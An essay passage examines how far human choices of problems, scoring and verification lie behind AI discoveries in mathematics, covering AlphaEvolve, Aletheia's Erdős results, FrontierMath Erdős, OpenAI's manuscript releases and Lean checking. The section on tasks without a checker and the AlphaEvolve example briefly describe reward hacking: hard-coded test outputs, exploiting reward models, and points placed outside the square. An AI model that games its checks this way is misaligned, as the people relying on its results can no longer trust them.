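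The network with mismatched records must have worked out its routes internally, because its written steps described other mazes. But it hadn't learned a general search method. It had trained on mazes without loops, and even after reinforcement learning it solved only 0.4% of the cave-like mazes, which can have loops. A* solves both kinds the same way. The pattern-matching claim predicts this kind of steep drop on unfamiliar mazes.

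### Tasks without a checker

Verifiable rewards mainly weaken the claim about human selection. In mathematics and programming, models keep improving when no person rates their answers, and in Absolute Zero no person chose the individual problems. People still decide what the checker counts as success, and a badly designed checker can reward the wrong thing. Tests for a sorting program might accept code that has the expected outputs written into it and never sorts anything. Whether a model learns to exploit such a loophole depends partly on its ability. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce the trick can't learn to use it.

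Many tasks have no reliable checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but it can't check in the same way whether an essay is persuasive or advice is wise. For general requests, DeepSeek instead used reward models, as developers do when training on human preferences. It added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because a model trained against them for longer may learn to exploit their mistakes. For tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek used examples annotated by people and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

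## Who selects when AI produces new results

Suppose a company's model has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem in mathematics. If the company tries it on 1,000 problems, it can expect about ten solutions. A far more capable model might also produce ten solutions by solving all of the only ten problems it tried. If only the solutions were announced, the two announcements could look identical.

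Before a discovery is reported, a person or program has to pick the problem, decide how many attempts to make and how to score them, check whether the result is correct, and judge whether it is worth reporting. The claim that AI depends on human selection can be true of some of these choices and false of others.

### Searching with a scoring program

In a generate-and-filter system, a model produces many candidates and a program discards most of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way on computer code, in a process that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. Suppose a mathematician wants to place 11 points in a square so that the two closest are as far apart as possible:

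1. The mathematician describes the problem in words, writes a simple starting program, such as one that places the points at random, and supplies an evaluator. The evaluator runs a program and reports the smallest distance between any two of its points.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model changes them. For example, it might make the points push one another apart before they settle.
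4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the best valid programs to its collection and returns to step 2.

The last step also preserves variety, because a search that kept only the best program so far could get stuck. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to computing on encrypted data, AlphaEvolve can evolve separate populations of programs side by side, or consider a program's length and complexity as well as its score.

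People make all the choices in step 1, and AlphaEvolve's designers wrote the rules for step 5. Nobody has to compare programs in the steps between. Step 1 is difficult to get right. For example, if the evaluator doesn't check that the points lie inside the square, the search will soon get a high score by placing them far apart, outside it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules led it to valid solutions.

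### From 700 problems to five new answers

AlphaEvolve suits problems whose answers a program can score. Many mathematical problems require a proof instead, and an almost correct proof may be useless.

The best-known tests of AI on such questions draw on the many hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks some as open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

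That December, Google DeepMind tried all 700 problems then marked open. It used Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini model. (An agent is a model connected to tools, which works through many steps without a person directing each one.) Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reported how many answers survived each stage:

| Stage | Answers left | Who or what made the selection |
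|---|---|---|
| **Problems marked open** | 700 | Bloom's website |
| **Possibly correct** | 212 | Aletheia's own checker, a language model |
| **Clear enough to grade** | 200 | Mathematicians |
| **Technically correct** | 63 | Mathematicians |
| **Correct answer to the intended question** | 13 | Mathematicians |
| **Apparently new** | 5 | Mathematicians, after searching the literature |

The machine's selection spared people from reading 488 answers, but 137 of the 200 it passed on to them were fundamentally flawed. Nobody graded the discarded answers, so the number of good ones among them is unknown.

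Fifty of the correct proofs were worthless because they answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. In some cases, a condition was missing from the website or from Erdős's own statement, which made the problem trivial. More often, Aletheia had chosen the wrong meaning of an ambiguous technical term. Feng and colleagues found it hardest to check whether a solution already existed and whether Aletheia's solution addressed the intended problem. At one point they had counted nine new solutions instead of five. A later DeepMind paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), claims only four.

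Feng and colleagues also judged that none of the five would merit a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of graduate-student exercises. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include old solutions that Aletheia only located, and some of the 700 problems had never really been open. The survey counts about twice as many results on Erdős problems from collaborations between people and AI as from AI alone.

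The human-selection claim holds in this study. Aletheia wrote the arguments, but without the mathematicians its output would have been 212 answers, of which about one in 16 correctly answered the intended question.

### Problem sets with every failure counted

A fixed list of problems prevents a developer from reporting only the successes. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own current research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company ran an internal model on all ten. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts accepted about five of OpenAI's solutions and that most assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

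The mathematician Daniel Litt estimates in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that all the models together solved about eight problems. They also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Scientific American reports that the organisers paid experts to spend two days together grading the answers for the second round.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark that avoids the grading problem by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

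The run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the accompanying paper, calls this a modest price for an important open problem. Epoch gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
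| **1** | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| **74** | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| **126** | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| **548** | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| **571** | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each famous problem Astra solved cost about $44,000, counting its 172 unsuccessful attempts at the other 63. This table leaves out those attempts, so it makes the cost look like a few hundred dollars per problem.

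But the table is also evidence against the idea that AI discoveries are lucky picks from many failures. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, ten in all. Somebody had to find out which problems it could solve, but nobody had to search through many bad answers to these two for a good one.

The low score may understate what Astra could do, since a model must both find a proof and write it in Lean. An OpenAI model proved one Erdős result in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of an advanced theorem that the 18 pages cite.

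By 29 October, the number of problems solved by people and AI systems had grown to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI.

### The unit-distance problem

The 18-page proof concerns the most admired of these results, which is about how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with spacing 1 have 12 such pairs. A finer grid can have more pairs per point. If the spacing is 1/5, a point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1. Four are horizontal or vertical, and eight are diagonal because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. A large grid with this spacing has nearly $6n$ pairs.

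Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than such grids, so that the number of pairs is at most

$$n^{1+o(1)},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof and later raised the prize to $500. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed $\delta>0$, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. The proof builds them with algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary number system.

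Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation of it. One of them, Noga Alon of Princeton, called the argument a "spectacular solution" in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Liu writes that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

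Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) says that the model solved the problem "in one shot". If so, nobody selected this disproof from several attempts at the same problem. But OpenAI found it while testing the model on open research problems, and one attempt at each of many problems still adds up to many attempts. Epoch AI noted in September that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the disproof as evidence that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but this doesn't establish how often it does so.

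The same information was missing in August, when OpenAI released solutions or major advances on ten more problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection. The company said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes this as the total for all ten. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent such sums on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged some failures, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company didn't say how many.

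### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and was publishing 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, these were the results the company considered significant enough to publish.

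That is about one group for every 11 problems, but it isn't a success rate, because OpenAI hadn't confirmed all the results and may have left out correct ones it considered minor. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

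About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to the repository. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had taken from it. It also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims or add missing assumptions.

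OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

Specialists have read only a small part of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) cites Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who told New Scientist that he had looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Sutherland nevertheless expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and Michael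 Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics.

OpenAI made the final selection, but it may not have chosen all the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model generated these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

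### How much checking machines can do

Lean can check a proof without any trust in the model that wrote it, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant or whether the answer matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about OpenAI's ten August results, which all had Lean proofs but had not been peer reviewed. Aletheia's 50 correct answers to the wrong questions could all have passed a Lean check if someone had formalised the questions with the same misreadings.

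The issue came up again in September, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines, and Liu reports a dispute over whether its formal statement matches the claim as stated in ordinary mathematics.

In a much larger case that Liu describes, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released a short note and a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines. The announcement doesn't confirm the proof, and nobody will read the whole file. If mathematicians accept the proof because of that file, they will have checked a short statement themselves and relied on a program to check the rest.

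A person or another model has to check proofs written in ordinary language. Rethlas, which Liu at Stanford helped build, uses one agent to write a proof and another to look for mistakes. The second agent receives only the proof and its references, not a record of how the first agent arrived at it. The first agent revises the proof until the second finds no errors or gaps.

Such a system is only as good as its checker. Liu's notes include a test of checking methods on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them wrong. The researchers set each method to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions, then measured how many wrong ones it caught. They used a weak model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to imitate work on problems that a model cannot reliably handle.

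| Method | Wrong solutions caught |
|---|---|
| **One verdict from the model** | 0% |
| **A vote among 16 verdicts** | 35.9% |
| **OSVerify: one agent suggests errors, another confirms them** | 58.0% |
| **OSVerify with extra training for the second agent** | 62.3% |

Even the best method accepted more than a third of the wrong solutions. With stronger models, OSVerify found a mistake that OpenAI's review had missed in each of 11 of the company's preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. The tool comes from Liu's own circle, so independent tests would be more convincing. Still, the results suggest that machines can take over much of the search for errors while people decide which errors are real and serious.

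### Disputes over the source of an idea

People may also have contributed to a discovery before the model started work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

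If the group's account is right, people had chosen the object of study and done part of the research before Claude contributed anything. Claude's contribution would still have value. But the findings a user shares with a model may be unpublished, in which case a literature search like the one Feng and colleagues did could not show how much the model's result depended on those findings.

A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the problem and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. One of the August results, the existence of a non-sofic group, also led to complaints. Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers by people had already brought the solution closer, and that OpenAI ignored them in its publicity. He added that the company's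 mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper.

Models can also use other people's ideas without anyone intending it. Aletheia produced correct solutions to three Erdős problems that people had already solved. Feng and colleagues searched its written reasoning and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions, but it might have learned them in pretraining, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

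### Agents that run the research

AlphaEvolve varies programs inside a search that a person has set up. Developers now also give agents a research question and let them choose the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two unpublished research questions connected with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting studies. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

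Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. The judges had also worked on the same questions, so they were well informed but perhaps attached to their own approach. The results are still informative, because the agents could write and run the code but did not produce research that these experts would accept. A program can check whether code runs but can't easily check whether an experiment answers the question, and the agents had to make that kind of judgement themselves.

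In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Human researchers supervise this work.

The figure is hard to interpret because the company measured its own product and used its own models to make the ratings. It also counts work as led by Claude even when a person made some of the choices. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run failed, Claude may plan and carry out the whole investigation, but the researcher chose the problem and can reject the answer. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large, and if it is roughly right, many of the smaller decisions within a project no longer need a person.

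Machines therefore make some of the five choices much more than others. Programs already handle most of the scoring, and Lean can check whether a proof is correct once people agree on its statement. Models may have begun to pose some of their own problems. In every case here, people still decided which results to announce, and mathematicians had to work out what the results meant.

### New proofs and the pattern-matching claim

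If a model proves a theorem that nobody has proved before, it can't have looked up the proof. None of Epoch's 68 problems had a known solution when the benchmark began, and the models' training data ended before then, so their successes on these problems rule out lookup as well as any test can.

Some AI solutions to Erdős problems could come from a system that recombines familiar methods and applies them to new cases. Feng and colleagues describe several of these solutions as close to earlier human arguments. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729 seem to follow work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 has no obvious human model, but it uses a classical idea and a known criterion.

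The unit-distance proof is harder to explain this way. Its tools from number theory were well established, but a problem about points on a plane doesn't look like the problems mathematicians normally use them for. Alpöge's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which he found with Claude in July, is also hard to explain this way. The conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be run backwards, and the disproof is a formula in three variables for which this fails. infinitefaculty's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought it very unlikely that brute force could have found the formula.

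Every step of a Lean proof follows from a short list of fixed rules, whether a person or a model wrote it. A critic could answer that the model still only combined known methods, which is true in one broad sense, but in that sense all of mathematics is pattern matching.

Chang and colleagues' definition is stricter. Bringing number theory into plane geometry doesn't look like swapping interchangeable parts, but nobody can confirm that without the models' training data. The new proofs are therefore good evidence against the narrow versions of the claim, but they aren't the formal refutation that Chang and colleagues' test would provide.

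Like Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, infinitefaculty argues that people do mathematics largely by noticing patterns and use formal symbols as a tool. The essay cites the Mathematical Olympiad, where DeepMind's 2024 system searched for proofs in Lean and reached the silver-medal standard. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language did better. This makes it plausible that proving a theorem requires, in large part, a good sense of pattern, though the two systems also differ in many other ways.

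Liu thinks current systems work largely within the "convex hull of known techniques", though he says this isn't a well-defined notion. He considers them weak at building new theories, which is a different task from settling a question someone has already stated. *FrontierMath Erdős* measures only whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find good ones, though Erdős was celebrated for both.
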